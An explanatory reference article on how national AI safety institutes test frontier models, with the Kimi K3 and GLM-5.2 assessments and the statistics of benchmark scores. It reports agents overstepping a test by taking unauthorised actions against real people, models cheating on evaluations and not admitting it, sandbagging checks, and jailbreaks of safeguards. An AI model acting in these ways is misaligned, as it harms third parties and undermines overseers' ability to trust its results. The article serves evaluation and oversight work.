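# Technical Verification and Technical Guides in National AI Safety Institutes, and How They Differ from Policy Work

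## What national AI safety institutes are, and what counts as technical work

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on how to make them safe. The United Kingdom set up the first one in November 2023, the same month it hosted an international summit on AI safety. The United States and Japan followed in February 2024, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan from Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the Japanese institute. Ten members now meet in an international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

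Several of these bodies have dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute within the standards agency NIST and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The institutes' international network (the Network) has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has kept its name, and it publishes which of each team's tasks it regards as technical.

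### Why governments founded them, and what they can compel

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), explained why a government should do this work itself. Companies did most of the testing of their own most advanced models, with no common standard of quality and no way for outsiders to check the results. Tests that involve national security also require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers also could not make good policy for a technology they did not understand. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity".

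The institute is not a regulator. It does not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Companies share information with it voluntarily.

Three years later, UK AISI still needs companies' consent to access their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but points out that it cannot legally make a company hand a model over. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists this missing power among ten gaps. The government has moved to close part of the gap. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect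 AI companies and test their systems.

The United States also relies on cooperation. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable models of the day. It had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. J-AISI works through agreements such as the memorandum of cooperation it signed with the US developer Anthropic in October 2025. The European Commission is an exception among Network members because it also administers a binding law, the EU AI Act.

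An institute that cannot give orders has influence only through what it publishes and what it tells ministers and companies. So it matters a lot whether a document is a test result, a set of instructions or a statement of policy.

### Two teams that both write guides

J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026, in six teams. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), dated 31 March 2026, contains a short task list for each. The lists for the Framework Team and the Technology Team run partly in parallel:

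| Framework Team | Technology Team |
|---|---|
| Survey | Survey |
| Guide development | Technical guide development |
| Framework international coordination | International technical coordination |
| (no equivalent) | Activity map development |
| (no equivalent) | Technical verification |

"Survey" here means research in general. The activity map, which J-AISI first published in February 2025, is a chart of all the kinds of work that AI safety involves.

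Both teams write guides, so writing guidance does not in itself make someone a policy official. The Japanese original, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), has the same small difference in wording, with ガイド整備 (guide development) for the Framework Team and 技術ガイド整備 (technical guide development) for the Technology Team. Neither version explains what "technical" adds.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's December 2025 recruitment guide, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), is more helpful. According to its job descriptions, the Framework Team prepares shared principles for companies and public bodies in any sector, helps update the government's AI Guidelines for Business, and drafts advice for chief AI officers. It looks for people who understand risk management and can map one set of guidelines onto another. The Technology Team designs and runs benchmarks, builds test environments, and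 writes guides on what to evaluate and how to test a system by attacking it. It looks for people who have developed AI systems or know how to evaluate them.

As a rough rule drawn from these descriptions, a guide is technical if a reader can carry out its steps on a particular AI system and get a result. It is framework work if it tells an organisation what to aim for and who should be responsible.

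The rule does not classify every case clearly. The Japan AI Safety Institute acknowledges that businesses could not test directly from its two main technical guides, because someone with specialist knowledge first had to turn the text into test items and datasets. The division between teams was not strict either, since the Security Team's duties included checking AI systems for vulnerabilities. English team names are also a weak guide to what the staff do. By July 2026 the secretariat had three groups, one of which is called 安全検証グループ ("safety verification group") in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) but "Security Team" in the English edition of the same slides (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

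### What "technical verification" means

J-AISI lists technical verification as a task but does not define it. The Japanese term is 技術的検証 (*gijutsuteki kenshō*), and *kenshō* is a broad word for checking something against evidence. Japan's Cabinet Office uses the same word for the whole institute's purpose, describing the institute as a neutral public body that checks whether AI is safe and reliable.

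This reference therefore uses its own definition, not the institute's. Technical verification means running an AI system, a test method or a guide's procedure, and recording whether it does what its makers or authors claim. For an AI system, a tester might send several hundred requests for malicious software to a chatbot whose developer says it refuses them, and count the refusals. For a test method, the tester might run an automatic scoring program on answers that people have already marked, and check how often its scores match theirs. For a guide, the tester follows the written steps on a trial system. J-AISI did this with its red teaming guide and used the results to add detailed procedures to the March 2025 edition.

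It is less clear how much verification the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) was doing when it published the task list. In its recruitment guide, J-AISI says the Technology Team will build the basis for technical verification "from now on" (今後は). In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office judged that J-AISI lacked the people and money to make its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and had ended up producing only guides for companies. J-AISI had released an open-source evaluation tool in September 2025, but according to the Cabinet Office, NEC and other contractors built such tools and J-AISI put its name on them. The Cabinet Office was arguing for expansion, so it had some reason to stress the weaknesses, but the future tense in J-AISI's own guide is consistent with its assessment. J-AISI's verification work up to then seems to have consisted mainly of trying out guides and tools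 and joining tests with other institutes.

Engineers usually distinguish verification, which means checking whether something meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether it suits its intended use. Japanese standards have separate words for the two, 検証 and 妥当性確認. For a test of 500 questions about medicines, verification would include confirming that the software marks all 500 answers according to the stated rules, while validation would include finding out whether models with high scores give patients safer advice. A test that does well on verification may do badly on validation. The boundary depends on the claim being checked, however. If the claim is that the test's score predicts harm to patients, verifying it requires the same kind of evidence as validation.

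Conformity assessment is a formal check, often by an accredited body, that a product or organisation meets a standard. Certification is the kind of conformity assessment that ends in a certificate. For example, a company can seek certification of its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages its work with AI. Technical verification requires no standard or accreditation, and it produces a record of results. At J-AISI, the Standards Team was responsible for studying certification. A separate working group studies conformity assessment, and J-AISI announced its first report in *2025年度 適合性評価SWG 活動報告書の公開*. The report considers what a comprehensive assessment would have to cover: the AI service, the organisation behind it, and the way people and the system work together.

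Arms control experts use "verification" in another sense. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines it as any process that lets states judge whether other parties to an agreement are complying with it. One of their schemes would install special hardware in data centres so that a state could show that its computations had followed agreed rules without revealing their content. Verification in this sense checks a state's conduct rather than the behaviour of a product, which is what an institute examines when it tests a chatbot.

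### Five kinds of output

An institute's work can reach the public as a test report, technical guide, technical standard, policy framework or law, though the institute writes only some of these itself. J-AISI has had some part in each of the examples below.

| Output | Example | Who writes it | Who uses it | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | Reports on the Network's second and third joint testing exercises (2025) | The institutes that ran the tests | Other testers, AI developers, government advisers | No |
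| Technical guide | J-AISI's Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety | Technical staff of an institute | People who build, supply or test AI systems | No |
| Technical standard | ISO/IEC 42001 and its Japanese edition, JIS Q 42001 | Expert committees of standards bodies | Companies, auditors, certification bodies | Only if a contract or law requires it |
| Policy framework | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | Two ministries, with J-AISI as joint secretariat for revisions | Managers in organisations that develop, supply or use AI | No |
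| Law | Japan's AI Act (2025) | Parliament | Government bodies, businesses, courts | Yes |

Standards are the hardest to classify as technical or policy work. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but a customer may insist on it, and legislators can give a standard legal weight. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Members of J-AISI's Standards Team chaired the committees that drafted two further Japanese standards, JIS Q 42005 and JIS Q 42006.

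Japan's AI Act, which came fully into force on 1 September 2025, demands rather little of businesses. In *AISIの活動紹介*, Akiko Murakami (村上, 2026), executive director of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), explains that the Act requires businesses to cooperate with the state's measures and gives the state the tasks of guidance, advice and information. Technical staff have a supporting role, since J-AISI plans to help with investigations under Article 16 of the Act, for instance into deepfakes and copyright infringement. The same institute can therefore contribute to both a non-binding document and an inquiry with a legal basis, so readers can't tell much about a publication's legal force from the institute's name on it.

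### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. A tester might give a model 50 programming tasks with a two-hour limit and no internet access, then record how many it completes. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology named four early priorities for evaluation: capabilities that could help someone cause harm, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and abilities that might lead to a loss of human control.

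A benchmark is a common form of evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule to compare models. In October 2025, J-AISI began a project to build safety benchmarks with Japanese companies and researchers. Slides from AIST (2025), a national research institute, list draft categories, including discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation and robotics. The organisers planned to publish the training data and keep the evaluation data secret. Secret test questions are called held-out data. Without them, a model may score well only because its developers trained it on the answers.

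Red teaming means testing a system as an attacker would, to find its weaknesses before someone with bad intentions does. The tester can change approach after each failure, which a fixed benchmark does not allow. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four specialists at UK AISI trying to get a chatbot to give information about a biological weapon. When it refused, they turned to their own algorithm to get past the refusal.

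Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves three problems out of ten with one try at each. With a calculator, clearer instructions and five tries at each, it might solve seven. A tester who stopped at the first result would have underestimated the model. In 2023, the UK department listed this problem as a subject for research, calling it the "evaluation-capability gap".

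Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. To measure it, researchers might ask 100 volunteers to carry out a laboratory exercise with a search engine, and another 100 to do it with a search engine and a chatbot. If 20 succeed in the first group and 35 in the second, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model can score very well on written biology questions and still provide little uplift, for example if the volunteers fail at the hands-on work rather than the theory.

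## How an institute tests an AI model, step by step

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes how the institute runs an evaluation, from the first concern about a model to the finished report. The institute has changed its software and security since then, but the evaluations that it and the US centre published in 2026 follow much the same order. The table divides the work into nine steps.

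| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the risk and question | Knowledge of how someone could cause harm | A skill to measure | The test covers only part of the route to harm |
| 2. Obtain access | A developer's consent, or a published model | A model the testers can run | Access comes late or leaves out a version the testers need |
| 3. Choose or build tasks | The question, expert advice, existing benchmarks | Tasks, scoring rules, human scores for comparison | Tasks are too easy, or impossible because of a fault |
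| 4. Isolate the test | Tasks, computers, network rules | A closed test environment | The model reaches systems outside the test |
| 5. Elicit best performance | The model and some practice tasks | Prompts, tools and a computing budget | Testers stop too early and underestimate the model |
| 6. Run and score | Everything from steps 3 to 5 | Scores and a record of each run | The automatic marker makes mistakes |
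| 7. Read the records | The record of each run | Corrected scores | Cheating and faulty runs go unnoticed |
| 8. Review | A draft report | Findings the institute will stand behind | The release date leaves too little time |
| 9. Report | The reviewed findings | Private advice, sometimes a public report | Outsiders see too little of the method to judge the result |

### Choosing the risk and the question

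Testers begin by working out how a model could contribute to harm, which AISI calls risk modelling. They ask who might misuse the model and which of its skills would remove an obstacle for that person. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and testers can copy them from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. When a skill is too dangerous to test directly, testers need a safer substitute task and evidence that it is a fair substitute. They also need to cover the whole risk, because UK AISI found that models' performance varied greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

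Ideally, the testers also decide in advance what result would be alarming. UK AISI calls such a level a capability threshold, and crossing it should trigger some action to reduce the risk. In 2024 the institute had begun to identify thresholds, but attaching a set of tests to each one was still a long-term aim.

The institute must also choose which models to test. In its first year it focused on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and it suggested the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this approach could miss other risky systems. The institute can test a model before or after release, and a new feature such as web search may be a reason to test it again.

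### Getting access to the model

The leading US companies keep their most capable models on servers they control, so testers need the companies' agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US centre in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* (2026). On 5 May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before and after release. By that date it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. The agreements also provide for testing in classified environments, and specialists from other parts of government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

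The government has not disclosed the details of the agreements, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026). The article also argues that compulsory testing before release would put US developers at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day in May, and it already had voluntary collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

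Testers need more access to a model than the public gets. Developers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or running separate filters that block them. If a model with safeguards fails to write an attack program, testers can't tell whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it. AISI therefore asks for both the version the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. It also wants to switch filters on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on particular tasks. Testers need to talk to the company's engineers and see the results of its internal tests. They also want a guarantee that the company will not log their questions.

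UK AISI doesn't always get all of this. In December 2025 it acknowledged that it often had no access to fine-tuning, and gave this as one reason it might be underestimating what models could do.

Time is also short. In 2024 UK AISI planned three levels of testing:

- Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report.
- Standard testing adds manual work and some red teaming, and takes one to two weeks.
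- Elevated testing can include full red teaming and studies with human volunteers, and takes several weeks.

A surprising or worrying result at one level leads to testing at the next. The institute called this its ideal rather than a settled routine, partly because nobody knew how often light tests would miss something that slower tests would find. It was also considering doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar version of a model, which would give testers more time but require them to show that the two versions were similar enough.

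An institute needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can run it. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff at the US centre downloaded a Chinese model's weights from the public site Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers under their own control, without using the developer's online service. They could take as much time as they wanted, but the centre warned that tests of the online service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

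### Choosing or building the tasks

UK AISI uses four main methods. The cheapest is a set of questions that software can mark. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), based on research on more than 30 models, describes two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry. People with a PhD or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. By 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts on the biology set, a score of about 61%.

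Question sets are quick and can cover many subjects, but they do not resemble the way people use AI. UK AISI uses their results to identify areas that need closer study. It also sets longer written tasks, such as writing full instructions for a laboratory procedure, and marks them out of ten. A score below five means the instructions lack something essential. To check the scores, the institute had some of the instructions carried out in a laboratory.

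Agent tasks test whether a model can take actions, not just answer questions. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps, such as running code and reading files, to complete a job. Testers give the model tools and instructions through a surrounding program called a scaffold. Many of UK AISI's agent tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a short piece of text hidden in a target computer system. These are easy to score because the agent either produces the text or doesn't. A cyber range is a larger version of this kind of challenge, with a simulated network of computers and a long chain of steps.

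Models have improved quickly at agent tasks. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of UK AISI's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed over 40%. The Trends Report still described models as struggling with realistic multi-stage attacks. By spring 2026, AISI had tested two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that could complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish.

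In expert red teaming, specialists may work through the steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. When they test safeguards, they look for a jailbreak, a way to get the model to answer requests it should refuse. By December 2025, UK AISI had found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it had tested, though some took much more effort than others. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to break those of another model released six months later.

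Those times measure how hard the safeguards are to defeat, not whether the answers were accurate or whether a beginner could have used them. Red teaming is also expensive, so the institute usually tests each scenario only once.

Human uplift studies come closest to measuring real use. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable set as those with only the internet, though the 95% range was wide, from 2.8 to 7.9. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would correspond to about 54% of the AI group. Because participants only wrote instructions, the study measured planning rather than laboratory skill.

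Such studies take too long to repeat for every model and every risk. UK AISI uses them to learn what level of ability is worrying, then tracks that level with automated tests. The US centre is preparing guidance on the method, and NIST is accepting comments on a draft until 22 February 2027.

Tasks also stop being useful when models become too good at them. In the US centre's GLM-5.2 assessment, all five models scored 95% or more on each of three school mathematics tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. A task that every model fails is no more useful, unless testers give marks for partial progress. UK AISI therefore recommends breaking hard tasks into stages, so that it can see a model getting closer to a dangerous ability before the model has it.

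### Isolating the test

Testers ask agents to break into computers, so they need to keep the agents away from real ones. They usually put the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside it.

UK AISI runs its tests with Inspect, software that it made open source in April 2024. Inspect handles the prompts and the agent's tools, and can pass answers to another model for marking. The institute has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for sandboxes and a program for analysing the records of test runs. The US centre also uses Inspect. It tested GLM-5.2 with Inspect's standard agent and rebuilt a public benchmark to run in Inspect. Shared software should make it easier for one institute to repeat another's test, although the two can still choose different settings.

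Isolating a model makes a test less realistic, because a human attacker has the internet and a model without it may do worse than it would in practice. In its cyber tests, UK AISI allowed agents onto the open internet to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge in July 2026, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive people. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

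The testers had given the agents the connection they used, so the agents had not broken out of the sandbox. Some runs also contained a faulty prompt that made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. The prompt does not fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs with correct instructions. The institute said it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Staff must now justify such access each time. The institute is also adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and extra checks that each task is solvable.

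### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation can take a lot of work. In one experiment, UK AISI spent two weeks refining the instructions and tools for a single model's cyber tests, and the model's success rate on practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best setup reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computation that an unrefined one needed.

Small changes can also affect scores. For the mathematics tests, the US centre used a prompt from GLM-5.2's developer that only specified how the model should lay out its explanation, answer and level of confidence. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower.

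If testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the model will look better than it is. UK AISI therefore keeps practice tasks and test tasks apart.

Testers also choose a computing budget, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent with more tokens can work for longer. In July 2026, AISI showed that raising the limit changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve. The limit therefore affects one of the institute's best-known figures, its estimate of the length of cyber task, in hours of expert work, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Its estimate three months earlier was a doubling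 every 8 months. The February figure is based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget in the Kimi K3 test described below.

### Running and scoring

UK AISI normally runs each task ten times for each model and averages the results, since a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Software can check a hidden flag or a multiple-choice answer. Open-ended answers are harder to mark, so experts write a marking guide and a second AI model applies it. Because that model can be biased or misapply the guide, staff compare its marks with experts' marks.

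The US centre also combines results from many tests into one number. It borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The centre presents ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. With 400 more points, that model would have odds of ten to one, or a chance of about 91%.

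The centre fitted this formula to 35 models and 15 benchmarks to produce its overall scale. Giving each model a single number makes it easy to compare models from different years, but a model that is good at mathematics and poor at programming can get the same number as one with the opposite strengths.

### Reading the records of runs

Testers read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did, because a score alone does not show how the model achieved it. They look partly for cheating, which here means completing a task in a way that the rules forbid or the designers did not intend, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

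UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model the institute checked in its cyber tests tried to cheat some of the time, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system outside the test. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026). Models did not reliably admit what they had done when asked afterwards, and their written reasoning often did not mention it either.

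Attempts to cheat affect scores less if they fail or the testers catch them. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US centre in November 2025, searched its old transcripts for runs in which cheating had led to a correct answer. They found it in at most 0.3% of runs in two widely used public benchmarks, but in 4.8% of runs in an internal benchmark, where models had crashed the target server instead of using the intended weakness and the automatic scoring had counted this as correct. These are minimum figures, but they suggest that the effect of cheating on scores depends heavily on how well the task is written.

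For every capability evaluation it publishes, UK AISI uses an AI model to search for cheating and has staff review the transcripts. It knows of no case in which undetected cheating raised a published score. The institute expects catching cheating to get harder as models improve, and the extra checking already delays its results.

A model might instead do badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for sandbagging and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming. The search could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its reasons.

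### Reviewing and reporting

UK AISI does much of its review before the test begins. Staff write down the method, the scoring rules and the kinds of claim they expect to make, and draft the report without the results. Research directors and outside advisers can then comment while there is still time to change the plan. AISI calls this preregistration, a term from medical and psychological research. Preregistration also makes it harder for testers to change the question after seeing the results. Testers leave the final prompts and settings open because they can only work those out by using the model.

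Another check is to reproduce someone else's published result. Before relying on its copy of GLM-5.2, the US centre reproduced the developer's scores on two benchmarks. If its own scores had been much lower, an error in the set-up would have been a likely cause.

The institute then sends its findings to different readers. A company may get details of a jailbreak so it can repair its safeguards, while officials get an assessment of the risk. Until December 2025, UK AISI had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The Trends Report names no models in its results and leaves out details of the most dangerous tasks. Readers can use it to follow the general direction of progress, but not to check one company's claims. The institute did name the models in its 2026 reports on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5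 and Kimi K3.

### A worked case: Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and US institutes tested how well it could carry out cyber attacks compared with earlier models. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. They said they ran only some of their cyber tests because of the way Kimi K3 was available online at the time.

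The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The benchmark gives partial credit, from triggering the faulty code up to running any program the attacker chooses on the target.

Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in June, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not reach the final and most serious stage for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it for 20 on average. The 32% score alone could mislead readers into thinking that Kimi K3 could fully exploit about a third of the flaws.

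The second test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had done so before, and the two most reliable had succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

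UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the best models but could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The one complete attack shows that this is possible, but ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would happen.

The testers also noted that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The US models had their system-level safeguards switched off for the comparison. The scores therefore compare what the models can do, and give little evidence of what a member of the public could get from each company's service.

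The two institutes listed several limits. The range had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off a security alert. Its designers had also built in a route to the end, which a real network may not have. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than the estimates for other models.

Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026). People who run the model themselves can remove its safeguards, so its lag behind the best closed models matters more than the safeguards do. For open-weight models in general, that lag may be shrinking. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading ones were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

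### A fuller record: GLM-5.2

The US centre had more time to test GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. The assessment covers general ability as well as cyber attacks, and its appendix gives the settings and budgets. The table shows six of the assessment's nine ability tests. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are Anthropic models, GPT-5.5 is from OpenAI, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is another Chinese open-weight model.

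| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: exploiting browser flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | n/a |
| CTF Archive Diamond: capture the flag | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in public software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
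| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: school mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 |

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It performed about as well as GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and about as well as Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber tasks. Its ExploitBench score was 21.4% (±0.9 points) in this assessment but 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment. A change in the set-up could explain the difference, which is a reason to compare models only within the same report.

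Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The US centre partly agreed, judging GLM-5.2 to be probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But on a private software test that the centre had written, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. In the table, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench, which is private, and by 12 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public. The gap may be smaller on the public test because some of its questions were in the models' training data.

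The centre tested safeguards separately, this time with the US companies' filters switched on. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests about cyber attacks. When the testers gave it ten ExploitBench tasks to complete as an agent, it refused none, probably because their wording was not openly malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. The centre regards these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because the testers used only prompts and did not alter the weights. NIST has since published an item on the next version, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026.

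## How far the test results can be trusted

The margin of ±0.9 points on GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score allows for chance, since a second run would probably have produced a slightly different score. It does not allow for faulty questions, mistakes by the marking program, or questions that were in the model's training data. Even without these errors, the score could be poor evidence about real-world harm.

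### Chance and the choice of questions

Suppose a model gets 70% on a benchmark of 200 chemistry questions. A tester may want to know how well the model does on those 200 questions, or how well it would do on similar chemistry questions in general. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalised accuracy".

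The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy are often about the same, but generalised accuracy is more uncertain. The uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes only from the model, which may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Generalised accuracy also depends on the choice of questions, because a different set of 200 might have been easier or harder. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a particular benchmark even when it is unclear which is better at that kind of question.

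An invented example shows how much this can matter. Testers ask a model 200 questions 10 times each, and it gets 70% of the 2,000 answers right. They want the standard error, which measures how far a score typically moves by chance. (A 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.) If they treat all 2,000 answers as independent, they get

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) ≈ 0.010, or about 1 percentage point.

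But suppose the model answers each question the same way every time. It gets 140 questions right ten times and 60 questions wrong ten times. The repeats add no information about other chemistry questions, so the testers really have 200 results:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or about 3.2 percentage points.

The 95% range is then about 64% to 76%, rather than 68% to 72%. A rival model's score of 74% would be outside the narrower range but inside the wider one.

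Most models fall somewhere between these extremes. With n questions and k attempts at each, the standard error for generalised accuracy is

√((B + W/k) / n)

where B is the variation between questions and W is the variation between attempts at the same question. In the example, B and W add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For benchmark accuracy, B drops out of the formula because the questions are fixed.

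| How the model behaves | Standard error for these 200 questions | Standard error for questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| It has a 70% chance on every question, every time | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| Half the variation is between questions and half between attempts | 0.7 points | 2.4 points |
| It answers each question the same way every time | 0 | 3.2 points |

More attempts at each question reduce only W. In the last row, asking each question a thousand times would not change the 3.2 points, so the testers would need more questions to reduce them.

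### NIST's statistical model

Keller and colleagues show how to estimate generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, a method that other fields have long used but AI testers rarely do. In plain notation:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. The relationship is the same as in the formula the US centre uses to combine benchmarks, but testers also treat each question's difficulty as a random draw from a larger population of questions, usually one that follows a bell curve. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. To estimate generalised accuracy, testers average these chances over the whole spread of difficulty, including levels that don't appear in the benchmark.

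The researchers tested the method on 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the new method's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from a simple average but had narrower margins of error. The simple average's usual margin was valid but wider than necessary for generalised accuracy, and much too wide for benchmark accuracy.

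The narrower margins rely on extra assumptions about the questions and may be wrong if those assumptions are wrong. Testers can check some of these assumptions against the data.

The method also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Either the questions that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models, or the labels were wrong.

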